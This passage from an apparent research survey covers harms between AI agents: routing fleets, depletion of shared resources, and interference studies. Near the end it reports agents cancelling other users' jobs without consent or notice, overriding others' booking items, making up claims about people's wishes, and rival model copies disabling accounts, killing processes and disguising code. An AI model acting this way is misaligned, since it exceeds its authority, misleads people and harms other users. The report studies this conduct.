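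*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) simulates 22 drivers who commute every day between the same two points. Each driver can take a short route, where they have to give way, or a longer one that has priority. The network has two equilibria, one where everyone takes the short route and the average trip lasts 53 seconds, and one where everyone takes the long route and it lasts 66 seconds.

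After 200 simulated days of human driving, Psarou and colleagues replaced ten of the drivers with autonomous vehicles. The vehicles differed from the humans only in how they chose a route, using algorithms that were rewarded for shortening their own trips. When only one driver was replaced, every algorithm quickly learned to take the route most drivers took. With ten vehicles learning at once, five of the seven algorithms were still choosing nearly at random after about 8,000 days. The 12 remaining humans stayed on the short route, and their average trip rose from 53 seconds to between 66 and 72 seconds. The vehicles' trips were about as long, so nobody gained. The loss arose because the vehicles failed to find their best routes, unlike in Pigou's and Braess's examples, where every driver makes the best choice given what the others do.

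The other two algorithms did find the short route after thousands of days, and human trips then took 51 and 56 seconds. But when the humans could also change their routes in response, the same two algorithms led to the longest human trips, at 74 and 78 seconds, because traffic drifted towards the long-route equilibrium.

Whether the side effect on human drivers was harmful or mildly beneficial also depended on which route the town's drivers had been used to taking. If they all began on the long route, replacing ten of them shortened the remaining humans' trips from 66 seconds to between 60 and 63, but left the vehicles' passengers worse off.

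A centrally trained version of one algorithm averaged 39.5 seconds, far below the 53 that Psarou and colleagues call the optimum. Either that figure is wrong or some mixture of the two routes is better than both equilibria.

The experiment is most relevant to fleets that learn by trial and error on public streets. Psarou and colleagues argue that operators would have to do at least some of their training there, because no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. That seems too strong, since an operator can calculate routes from live traffic data, as navigation apps do. Such a fleet wouldn't spend years choosing routes at random.

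### Selfish, altruistic and malicious fleets

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same group, used a more realistic setting and varied the vehicles' objectives. It simulated 1,200 drivers on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three routes for each of four pairs of origin and destination. After 1,000 days, autonomous vehicles replaced 377 of the drivers, each with its own learning algorithm. The vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers' knowledge stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000. The table compares trips at the end with trips just before the vehicles were introduced, averaged over three runs.

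| What each vehicle's reward favours | Vehicles' trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: a short trip for itself | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Collaborative: short trips for itself and the fleet | 4.3% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Social: short trips for itself and everyone | 4.2% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Competitive: a short trip for itself, long ones for humans | 4.6% shorter | 0.8% longer | 0.9% shorter |
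| Altruistic: short trips for everyone | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Malicious: long trips for humans | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

The selfish vehicles gained by crowding onto the fastest routes, and some humans moved to the slowest. The 0.7% harm to humans was small, probably a few seconds at most on trips that take one to three minutes on empty roads, and three runs are too few to be sure of a difference that size. Akman and colleagues also modelled people as choosing routes partly at random, and so sometimes taking a slow one, which may explain some of the vehicles' gain. The effect on humans differed widely by origin and destination, which the averages don't show.

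In the altruistic fleet, each vehicle's reward depended on the average travel time of everyone who set out within about five minutes of it, yet total travel time went up. A likely explanation is that one vehicle's choice of route barely changes this average, while hundreds of other learners change it constantly, so the vehicle can learn very little from its reward about whether it chose well. Including other people's interests in an agent's objective doesn't help much if the agent can't learn how to serve them.

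Lazar and colleagues had a similar aim and got a much better result. In their simulations, a single controller learned to route all the autonomous cars to reduce congestion for everyone, while human drivers kept picking the fastest route for themselves. On a network of parallel roads, the controller brought traffic from a jammed state to the best available equilibrium, and it did the same after accidents. The two studies also use different traffic models, and Lazar and colleagues assume that autonomous cars can drive closer together, so roads can carry more of them. Still, the contrast suggests that the altruistic fleet's goal was achievable and that its problem was having 377 separate learners.

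In another simulation, reported in *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) found that autonomous vehicles in Manhattan arrived sooner than human drivers under every objective they tested. This advantage shrank as the vehicles' share of traffic grew from 12.5% to 20%. Because both groups were in the same traffic, the comparison does not show whether human drivers were worse off than they would have been without autonomous vehicles.

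### Faster and slower learners

Agents on the same network can also differ in how quickly they learn. Michailidis and colleagues gave 200 agents a version of Braess's network with two starting points, 100 agents at each. The total equilibrium cost is 300 without the free link and 400 with it. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of every route's cost and shifts it towards each new experience by an amount set by the learning rate. Michailidis and colleagues kept the average rate at 0.2 but let agents from one starting point learn up to five times as fast as agents from the other. Each experiment ran for 10,000 rounds and was repeated 40 times.

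When all the agents learned at the same rate, the total cost ended up between 300 and 400, and the two groups did about equally well. With unequal rates the total was similar, but the faster learners had shorter trips and kept that advantage to the end. Opening the link widened the gap. A measure of total cost such as the price of anarchy doesn't show this kind of side effect, because the faster learners' gains roughly offset the slower learners' losses.

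Results from the metro model were more mixed. With the lines that exist today, learners reached the efficient total, although this could take thousands of rounds. In some runs, the slower group ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium. With the additional line and very unequal learning rates, some runs never became efficient, even though the equilibrium itself is efficient.

Michailidis and colleagues used the learning rate to represent differences between commuters, such as access to information or time to experiment, and they note that the same analysis applies to navigation systems that learn. It is less clear whether the analysis applies to commercial AI agents. A user who pays for a better agent may get one that adapts faster, but it would differ in many other ways from a Q-learning agent with a higher learning rate.

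### Language models on Braess's network

Agents built on language models usually choose routes by reasoning about a description of the situation, rather than by learning over thousands of rounds. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested such agents on two networks from a 2009 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, replacing the 18 human subjects with 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told each copy to maximise its own payoff and had the copies choose routes for 40 rounds.

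The first network has two routes, and each agent loses 10 points for every agent on its route, plus a fixed 210. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route and everyone loses 300 points. The second network adds a bridge that agents can cross without losing points. It lets an agent replace the fixed 210 with another stretch, where it loses 10 points for every agent on that stretch. With 18 agents, that loss is never more than 180, so each agent loses the fewest points by taking the bridge, whatever the others do. When all 18 take it, everyone loses 360 points.

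Goodyear and colleagues varied how they presented the history of the game. Each agent saw either the full transcript or a summary, either its payoffs or its regrets (how much more the best route would have earned), and either everyone's choices or only its own. An average of 4.7 of the 18 agents took the bridge when they saw full transcripts with payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when they saw summaries with regrets and only their own choices. Rapoport's human subjects were in between, at 14.8.

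On the second network, the prompts that brought agents closest to equilibrium generally lowered their payoffs, as Braess's paradox implies. On the first network, moving closer to equilibrium raised payoffs. Agents given full transcripts tended to crowd onto one route, leaving about 15% on the emptier one. The average cost is 340 when agents split 15 to 3, compared with 300 when they split evenly. Giving agents summaries instead raised the share on the emptier route to about 40%. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with full transcripts reacted mainly to the latest round. A two-road experiment with a shared warning, described later, also shows crowding among similar agents.

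Results on the second network show that summaries make agents better at finding the best route for themselves, which may or may not help the other agents. A developer who tested a prompt only on the first network would mistakenly conclude that summaries make agents better at sharing a road.

The numbers are probably out of date, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and much weaker than the agents people use now. All 18 players were also copies of it, with the same instructions and no way to communicate. More capable models should see more easily that the bridge is always the cheapest choice. If they are still told to look after only themselves, they will each pay 360 when they could have paid 300.

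## Depletion of a shared stock

The delay a driver causes on a congested road ends within minutes of the driver leaving, but the effects of depletion can last longer. Ana's agent finished its work at nine, yet Ben's agent still got errors at ten because the calls were gone. Economists call this a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and that whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. Fisheries and groundwater are the textbook cases, and the overnight token budget that Paliskara and colleagues tested is a further example.

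The database's call allowance resets at midnight whatever the agents do. A living stock is more fragile, because its growth depends on how much the users have left. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates the stock from the flow it yields each period. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever the fishers leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. They can take 50 tons a month forever. If they take 60, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80. If they take 60 again, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

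While the lake is recovering, each ton of fish someone catches in January means two tons fewer in February and four fewer in March. The harm keeps growing after the catch, and it also affects people who had not yet started fishing and so could not have bargained over it.

### How much self-interested agents take

The standard model covers a single period. Each of n agents takes an amount x, for a total of X, and each unit yields 120 − X after costs. The group's total value is therefore X(120 − X).

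One more unit adds 120 − X to the group's total yield but reduces by 1 the yield of each of the X units already taken. The group gains as long as 120 − X is greater than X, so the optimum is X = 60. Each unit then yields 60, for a total of 3,600.

A self-interested agent counts the same gain, 120 − X, but only the loss on its own x units. It stops when x = 120 − X. All n agents stop at the same amount, so X = nx, and solving x = 120 − nx gives x = 120/(n + 1).

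| Agents | Each takes | Total taken | Yield per unit | Total value | Value per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 | 100 |

If five agents took 12 units each, they would reach the optimum and each get 720. But an agent that then took a thirteenth unit would gain 47, while the other four would lose a total of 48. At the equilibrium total of 100, the others would lose 80 if one agent took another unit.

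Here n is the number of agents that decide independently, so it is a problem that agents are easy to copy. Suppose one of the five users runs two agents, each maximising its own score. Each of the six agents now scores 294, so that user gets 588 and the other four get 294 each. If all five users do the same, each user gets 238, well below the original 400. Copies that maximised their user's combined score would act as a single agent and would not cause this loss.

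### Gordon, Hardin and Ostrom

As the number of agents grows, the total taken approaches 120 and its value approaches zero. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, reached this conclusion about sea fisheries. A fishing ground that earns more than the cost of boats and labour attracts more boats, until the surplus, which economists call rent, has gone. Gordon argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was a sign that this rent was missing. On this account, fishers can lose the whole surplus before the fish run out.

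*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1, because he keeps the proceeds, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So every herdsman keeps adding animals, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Taken literally, an animal that adds 1 and destroys 1 leaves the group no worse off. In the standard model this happens at the optimum of 60, and the ruin comes from the animals added after that, which destroy more than they add. Hardin also wrote that each herdsman is compelled to add animals without limit, but in the model five agents stop at a total of 100, because each still bears a fifth of the damage.

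Hardin saw private property as the way to protect a pasture, and coercive laws or taxes as the way to protect air and water, which cannot be fenced. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's argument conceptually flawed because it traces the problem to free choice in a world of limited capacity and overlooks earlier literature on property rights, including Gordon's article. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected that common ownership does not mean unrestricted access, since communities have managed common property successfully since prehistory. Hardin later accepted part of this criticism and predicted ruin for an "unmanaged" commons in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

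In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had kept a shared resource going for generations with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it limited every herd without dividing up the land. Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. She presented them as features that the lasting institutions shared, not as proven causes of their success.

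### Ostrom's principles among software agents

Software agents can copy themselves overnight and come back under another name, which the villagers of Törbel could not do. This difference affects some of the principles much more than others.

| Ostrom's principle | Can it hold among software agents? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only if opening an account costs something or requires proof of who the user is |
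| Rules that fit local conditions and match what users take to what they contribute | Yes. An operator can change limits by the minute, and may have to, since the number of agents can double overnight |
| Collective choice: most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Yes, if each user has a vote. If each agent has one, a user with a thousand copies controls the result |
| Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | Measuring use is easier than at sea, because a service can log every request. Tracing requests to a user is harder, and the operator usually holds the logs |
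| Graduated sanctions, mild at first and heavier for repeat offenders | Poorly. An agent with a new account is always a first offender |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Probably, though agents that can file complaints for almost nothing might swamp them |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | This depends on the service's owner, who can usually override whatever the users agree |
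| Nested layers of organisation for larger systems | Within a company or a group of partners, yes. On the open internet there may be no higher layer |

Boundaries, voting and sanctions all depend on knowing which agents act for the same user. If an operator divides the optimal 60 units equally among accounts, five users with one account each get 12 units. If one of them opens four more accounts, each of the nine accounts gets about 6.7 units, and that user gets about 33 in total. Banning the extra accounts helps little if new ones are free, because the user loses only the price of replacing them.

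Charging for each unit avoids most of this difficulty. With a charge of 48 per unit, five self-interested agents take 12 each, and the operator doesn't need to know who they are as long as someone pays. If every user runs two independent agents instead of one, the total taken rises only from 60 to about 65. As with a road toll, users gain only if they get the money back, because each keeps 144 after paying, compared with 400 without the charge.

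Whether accounts can have stable owners depends on who runs the environment. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They list standards for agent identity among the things that controls depend on but that are still missing. Ostrom's principles look achievable wherever a contract covers each agent, but doubtful in open environments until such standards exist.

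Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, provide a little evidence on collective choice. They ran 12 small worlds in which six language-model agents elected an officeholder and competed for three paid tasks a day over 25 days. The winner assigned the tasks in half of the worlds, and a random draw assigned them in the other half. Elected allocators left tasks unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest spell any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. Elected allocators also gave themselves more of the work, and energy, the currency that kept agents running, became less equally distributed.

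### Agents that learn to harvest

Perolat and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents in a commons. The agents move around a grid collecting apples, and each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. A patch that the agents have stripped therefore stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

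A single agent learned to harvest apples sustainably. Groups did well at first, while the agents still moved at random and missed many apples. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become skilled enough at gathering apples to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as untrained agents had.

The groups later recovered because agents learned to knock one another out of the game with the beam, which left fewer harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the stock often ran out. When they gave it to only one agent in 12, that agent drove the others from a territory, harvested sustainably inside it and earned more than they did, while the others depleted most of the map. Rewards were much less equal on maps with walls that made territories easy to defend. The stock survived because some agents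 lost access to it, so its survival is poor evidence that the agents had stopped harming one another.

### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, now the usual test of language models in a commons. Its fishery works like the lake described above. Each month, five copies of a model privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. GovSim also has pasture and river pollution scenarios, which use the same mathematics. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts 12 months.

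GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. No run with the other eight models in the main results lasted the year, and most ended in the first month. An agent in a run that ended that early collected about 20 units, while sustainable harvesting would have brought it 120.

Much of this was a failure to think ahead. When Piatti and colleagues added a line telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, runs lasted four months longer on average. Four of the better models also overused the resource 22% more when the agents couldn't talk to each other.

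These models are now obsolete, and newer ones appear to do better when fish are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where each agent needs seven units a round to stay in the game. The lake can supply 50 units a round, and five agents need 35. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent left, in 72.5% of runs. This is only a rough sign of progress because the two tests differ, and GovSim's models had already done better in the fishery than in the pasture or the river.

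Rehm then let the agents write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which the fishery lasted and no agent starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could feed only four agents, the share was zero without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, which would have saved the rest, but then voted them down. In a controlled test, 8% of votes favoured an expulsion law when the ballot named the victim, compared with 55% when the expulsion was delayed and the ballot showed no immediate effects. When the agents could distribute a reserve of 100 units by law, the share of successful runs rose to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions.

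Agents also depleted a shared stock when it was scarce in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) managed homes that drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. When the reserve could renew as fast as the homes needed energy, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When demand exceeded the fastest possible renewal by 20%, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

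The homes could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested homes would sustain the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% would drain it much as the language models did. Short-sightedness therefore fits the loss better than self-interest alone, although the calculation considered only fixed policies and found an approximate equilibrium. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

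Agents that cannot talk may still share a resource. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prompted agents in GovSim to work out a division of the resource from the situation and each agent's publicly known role. The total gain was 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict one another's choices. The method relies on agents reasoning alike and so arriving at the same division, which is less likely when different companies built them.

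### Is restraint by one agent pointless?

Ana's agent may have little reason to hold back if other agents will take whatever it leaves. Perolat and colleagues treat it as a premise that even an agent able to foresee the depletion could not prevent it by restraining itself.

In the standard model, when one agent takes less from the stock, the others take most of what it leaves. If one of five agents cuts its take from 20 to 12, its share of the optimum, each remaining unit becomes worth more. The others then raise their takes from 20 to 21.6 each, and the total falls only from 100 to 98.4. They have taken 80% of what the first agent left. With n agents, the fraction is (n − 1)/n, or 99.9% for a thousand agents. In the five-agent case, the restrained agent's score drops from 400 to 259, and each of the others gains 67.

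If the other four agents keep taking more than 50 tons between them from the lake, the fifth can at best delay the collapse. If they take 48 tons, the stock will shrink if the fifth agent takes 10 tons but not if it takes 2.

The argument also assumes that restraint is meant to save the stock. If Ana's agent leaves 300 calls and Ben's agent uses them all, the allowance still runs out, but Ben gets his prices. An agent that wants to avoid harming others has a reason to hold back even when it can't save the resource, if whoever takes what it leaves needs it at least as much as its own user does.

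Hardin also objected that appeals to conscience are self-eliminating, because people who respond to an appeal to have fewer children leave fewer descendants, making each generation less responsive than the last. In the encyclopedia entry, he adds that restrained users who see others getting ahead start to grab their share too. Users of AI agents could produce a similar effect much faster by switching to whichever agent gets them more.

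Repetition changes the calculation, because others can make their restraint depend on yours. Suppose the five agents take 12 each for as long as everyone does, and go back to 20 forever once anyone takes more. The resource renews fully between rounds, and there is another round with probability δ. An agent that cheats does best by taking 36, which earns 1,296 once and 400 in every later round. Restraint earns 720 every round, so it pays if

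720/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,296 + 400δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 9/14, or about 0.64. The threshold rises to 0.77 for 11 agents and 0.96 for 100, so copying makes cooperation harder to sustain.

This threat requires monitoring only the total, so an agent can't escape it by changing its name. But the punishment falls on everyone, and one faulty agent among thousands could trigger it. If a lake's fish stock can collapse, carrying out the threat might also destroy the stock. Sanctions aimed at the offender avoid both problems, but they work only if the offender can't easily discard its identity.

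Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested such arrangements on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four short games where selfish play hurts everyone, though none has a stock that runs down. They proved that mediators and contracts can each support cooperation in equilibrium, as can repetition and full reputations when the chance of further rounds is high enough. Everyone playing selfishly is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't show which equilibrium agents will reach.

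The models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games, on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated much. Repeating the games with the same partners raised the average to 0.59. When players had new partners each round and a record of those partners' past behaviour, the average was 0.32, and a fuller record lowered it to 0.23. The average was 0.70 when players could hand over their decisions to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could make binding contracts with payments between players. The weak result for reputation, even with players who could not change their names, is discouraging for open environments, where agents will often deal with strangers.

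Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns more. In the unmodified games, the more cooperative models died out and the average fell to 0.02, which is consistent with Hardin's objection. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99 because models that cooperated with one another earned more than those that didn't.

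## Interference between agents that serve different users

In the examples so far, agents have harmed one another by using up something that others needed. They can also alter, block or undo one another's work. If Ana's agent had overwritten the spreadsheet where Ben's agent was saving its prices, an unlimited supply of calls would not have helped Ben. The two kinds of harm often occur together, because an agent that runs short of something can get more of it by stopping someone else's work.

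### One coordinator or one agent each

The overnight token budget is one of four environments that Paliskara and colleagues built, with 77 scenarios in all. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, and 20 times with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. Some teams could not send messages. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment.

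- **Token budget (25 scenarios).** The researchers described earlier share the budget in groups of 4, 8 or 16.
- **Merge queue (3 scenarios).** Four programmers each want a fix merged before a release, but the one or two machines that test the code cannot check every fix in time.
- **Clinic (24 scenarios).** Agents take calls for a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine one and find them another appointment.
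- **Group bookings (25 scenarios).** The assistants of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One person has a particular request, and the run succeeds if the final booking honours it.

In the table, the first number is for Opus 5 and the second for Sonnet 5, both in per cent.

| Environment and score | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with a remedy |
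|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, given a team lead who ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, relative to the best plan | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97, given a lead and a stated priority order |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and moved patients rebooked | 84, 74 | 71, 65 | 95, 92, given stricter booking instructions |
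| Group bookings: requests honoured | 88, 75 | 44, 37 | 58, 61, given house rules |

The token budget result held in most scenarios. Opus 5's coordinator beat its team in all 22 scenarios with usable data, and the other models' coordinators beat theirs in 18 to 22 of 25. The clinic figures call for more caution because Paliskara and colleagues kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which favours the coordinator. On the token budget, coordinators also fell well short of the best plan, so having separate agents explains only part of the teams' shortfall.

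### When nobody stops anything

In one token-budget scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs produce evidence for a product launch, and Viktor's ten are for a research paper. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and he has told his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's two can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically. Together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts a little over five hours, but most of the jobs need 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, the budget will run out with almost nothing finished. Stopping Omar's and Rosa's jobs and half of Viktor's at the start would leave work that needs 99 million tokens, which is within the budget.

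Teams that could not exchange messages reached only 7% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents never acted. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs that never finished. The agents' inaction let each user's jobs interfere with everyone else's, even though doing nothing is usually the safe way to avoid side effects.

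### Cancelling other users' jobs

The system let any agent cancel any job. Paliskara and colleagues counted a takeover whenever an agent cancelled another user's job, or cut it to zero workers, without the owner's consent and without telling them. The GPT and Qwen models averaged between 3.9 and 7.1 takeovers per run, compared with 0.59 for Sonnet 5 and none for Opus 5. The study also used Sonnet 5 to classify from the transcripts whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked these classifications against human judgments.

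Runs with takeovers usually had a higher total score than runs of the same scenario without them. This is only a correlation, and runs where more agents are active may have both more takeovers and better use of the budget. But the arithmetic above suggests that takeovers also raise the score directly. Somebody has to stop some jobs, and an agent that stops a stranger's low-priority job saves tokens for more important work.

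Whether Omar loses anything depends on the baseline. Compared with leaving his jobs alone, cancelling them does him no harm if the budget would have run out before they finished. If they would have finished, cancelling them harms him, even if Nadia gains more. That harm is a side effect by the rough test given earlier, because Nadia's agent cancels the jobs to get the tokens and would take them just as readily if Omar's jobs could continue.

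An agent that cancels another user's job is a poor judge of what that job is worth, because it has seen only its own user's request. If Nadia gains more than Omar loses when her agent cancels his job, the takeover seems fine by the standard of avoiding overall losses, and a rule against it would leave the group poorer. But that comparison covers only one night. Users who cannot rely on their jobs surviving may tell their agents to guard them, or to cancel other users' jobs first.

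The clinic's rules handle this better. An agent may move a routine patient to make room for a sicker one without asking the agent that made the booking, but only for medical reasons and never twice for the same patient. It must then tell the other agent, rebook the patient it moved, and phone them with an honest reason. These rules keep most of the benefit and limit the harm to any one patient. Banning such moves would delay care for urgent patients. In 75% of the cases where Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient who had explained everything in one call, they had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

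### Undoing one another's work

In one of the group bookings, four colleagues have a $92 limit on a shared food order. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two cheap side dishes are enough. An order that respects this costs $91.90. An agent that adds a certified dish to help Darius goes against his request and leaves less of the budget for everyone else.

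Paliskara and colleagues call such an edit an override. Between 65% and 77% of team runs had at least one override, depending on the model, and one Sonnet 5 run had 519. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made up a claim about someone's wishes or circumstances. Neither behaviour has been shown to cause the low scores.

House rules against changing other people's items without permission raised the share of requests honoured (see table), but 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs still included at least one override. More than 90% of the overrides to another user's items happened before that user's agent had sent any message.

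Agents that share a goal can also interfere with one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared codebase. A team of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and a team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

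In a second experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting goals. It told each copy to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but in a different language, and did not tell the copies about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as hostile. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' processes, and disguised their code as a rival's.

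Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not settle within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in. Truces often came once the agents realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions, so the agents fought partly because they didn't know this.

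### Blocking without meaning to

Agents can also block one another without changing anyone's work. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they end up in a deadlock, with each waiting for a neighbour to release a second fork. Any one agent could end the deadlock by putting down its fork, but none has a reason to go first.

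When the agents acted simultaneously and could not talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini:

- One round of messages before each move left the rate at 87%, but three rounds brought it down to zero.
- A rule that half the agents reach left first and the other half right first also brought it down to zero. Neighbours then tend to reach for the same fork, so one of them gets nothing and the circle of waiting can't form.
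- With ten agents instead of five, the rate fell to 10%.

These are older models and each rate comes from only 20 or 30 runs, but the ordering rule works for a logical reason that does not depend on the model. Every agent has to follow the rule, but it needs no messages or central authority.

### Competing interests or lost information?

Unlike the agents in a team, a coordinator has no single user to favour and reads every request in one context (the text a model has in view when it acts). A team might therefore do worse because its agents pursue different goals, or because none of them has enough information.

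The clinic scenarios help to separate these explanations because each has a version in which a patient explains everything in a single call and another in which the facts are scattered over several calls. In one scattered version, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean that he needs the test today.

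| Model | Coordinator's lead, facts in one call | Coordinator's lead, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 points | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 points | 15 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 points | 36 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 points | 25 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 10 points | 8 points |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap in the scattered version comes from lost information. For Opus 5 and Qwen, the gap is nearly as large when nothing is scattered, so most of it has another cause. In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, the agent that last dealt with the patient had all the facts but did not make the booking.

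Lost information also affects the group bookings. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order. But that agent had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time, because messages wait until an agent finishes its turn. Agents with the request in context honoured it in 56% to 68% of runs, and agents without it did so in 19% to 36%. Even the informed agents did worse than the Claude coordinators, which honoured it in 88% and 75% of runs.

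The merge queue offers a test of whether selfishness is the main problem. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a charter telling it to treat the four fixes as one release and rank them by value, but didn't add a coordinator. If selfishness were the main problem, the charter should have closed much of the gap with coordinated agents. Averaged over the three scenarios, it raised scores by only 2 or 3 points, while the coordinator's advantage was 11 points for Opus 5 and 15 for Sonnet 5. The agents may have ignored the charter, but it seems more likely that they agreed on the aim and still failed to agree on an order.

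Groups of agents with no competing interests can lose just as much. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates, when the facts that pointed to the better one were spread among them. Mythos 5's groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

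This means the gap between a coordinator and a team does not measure how much selfish agents harm one another. The evidence does not show that competing interests are harmless, because the requests in *Worse Together* were designed to leave room for compromise, unlike the fight over programming languages.

### Calendars and markets

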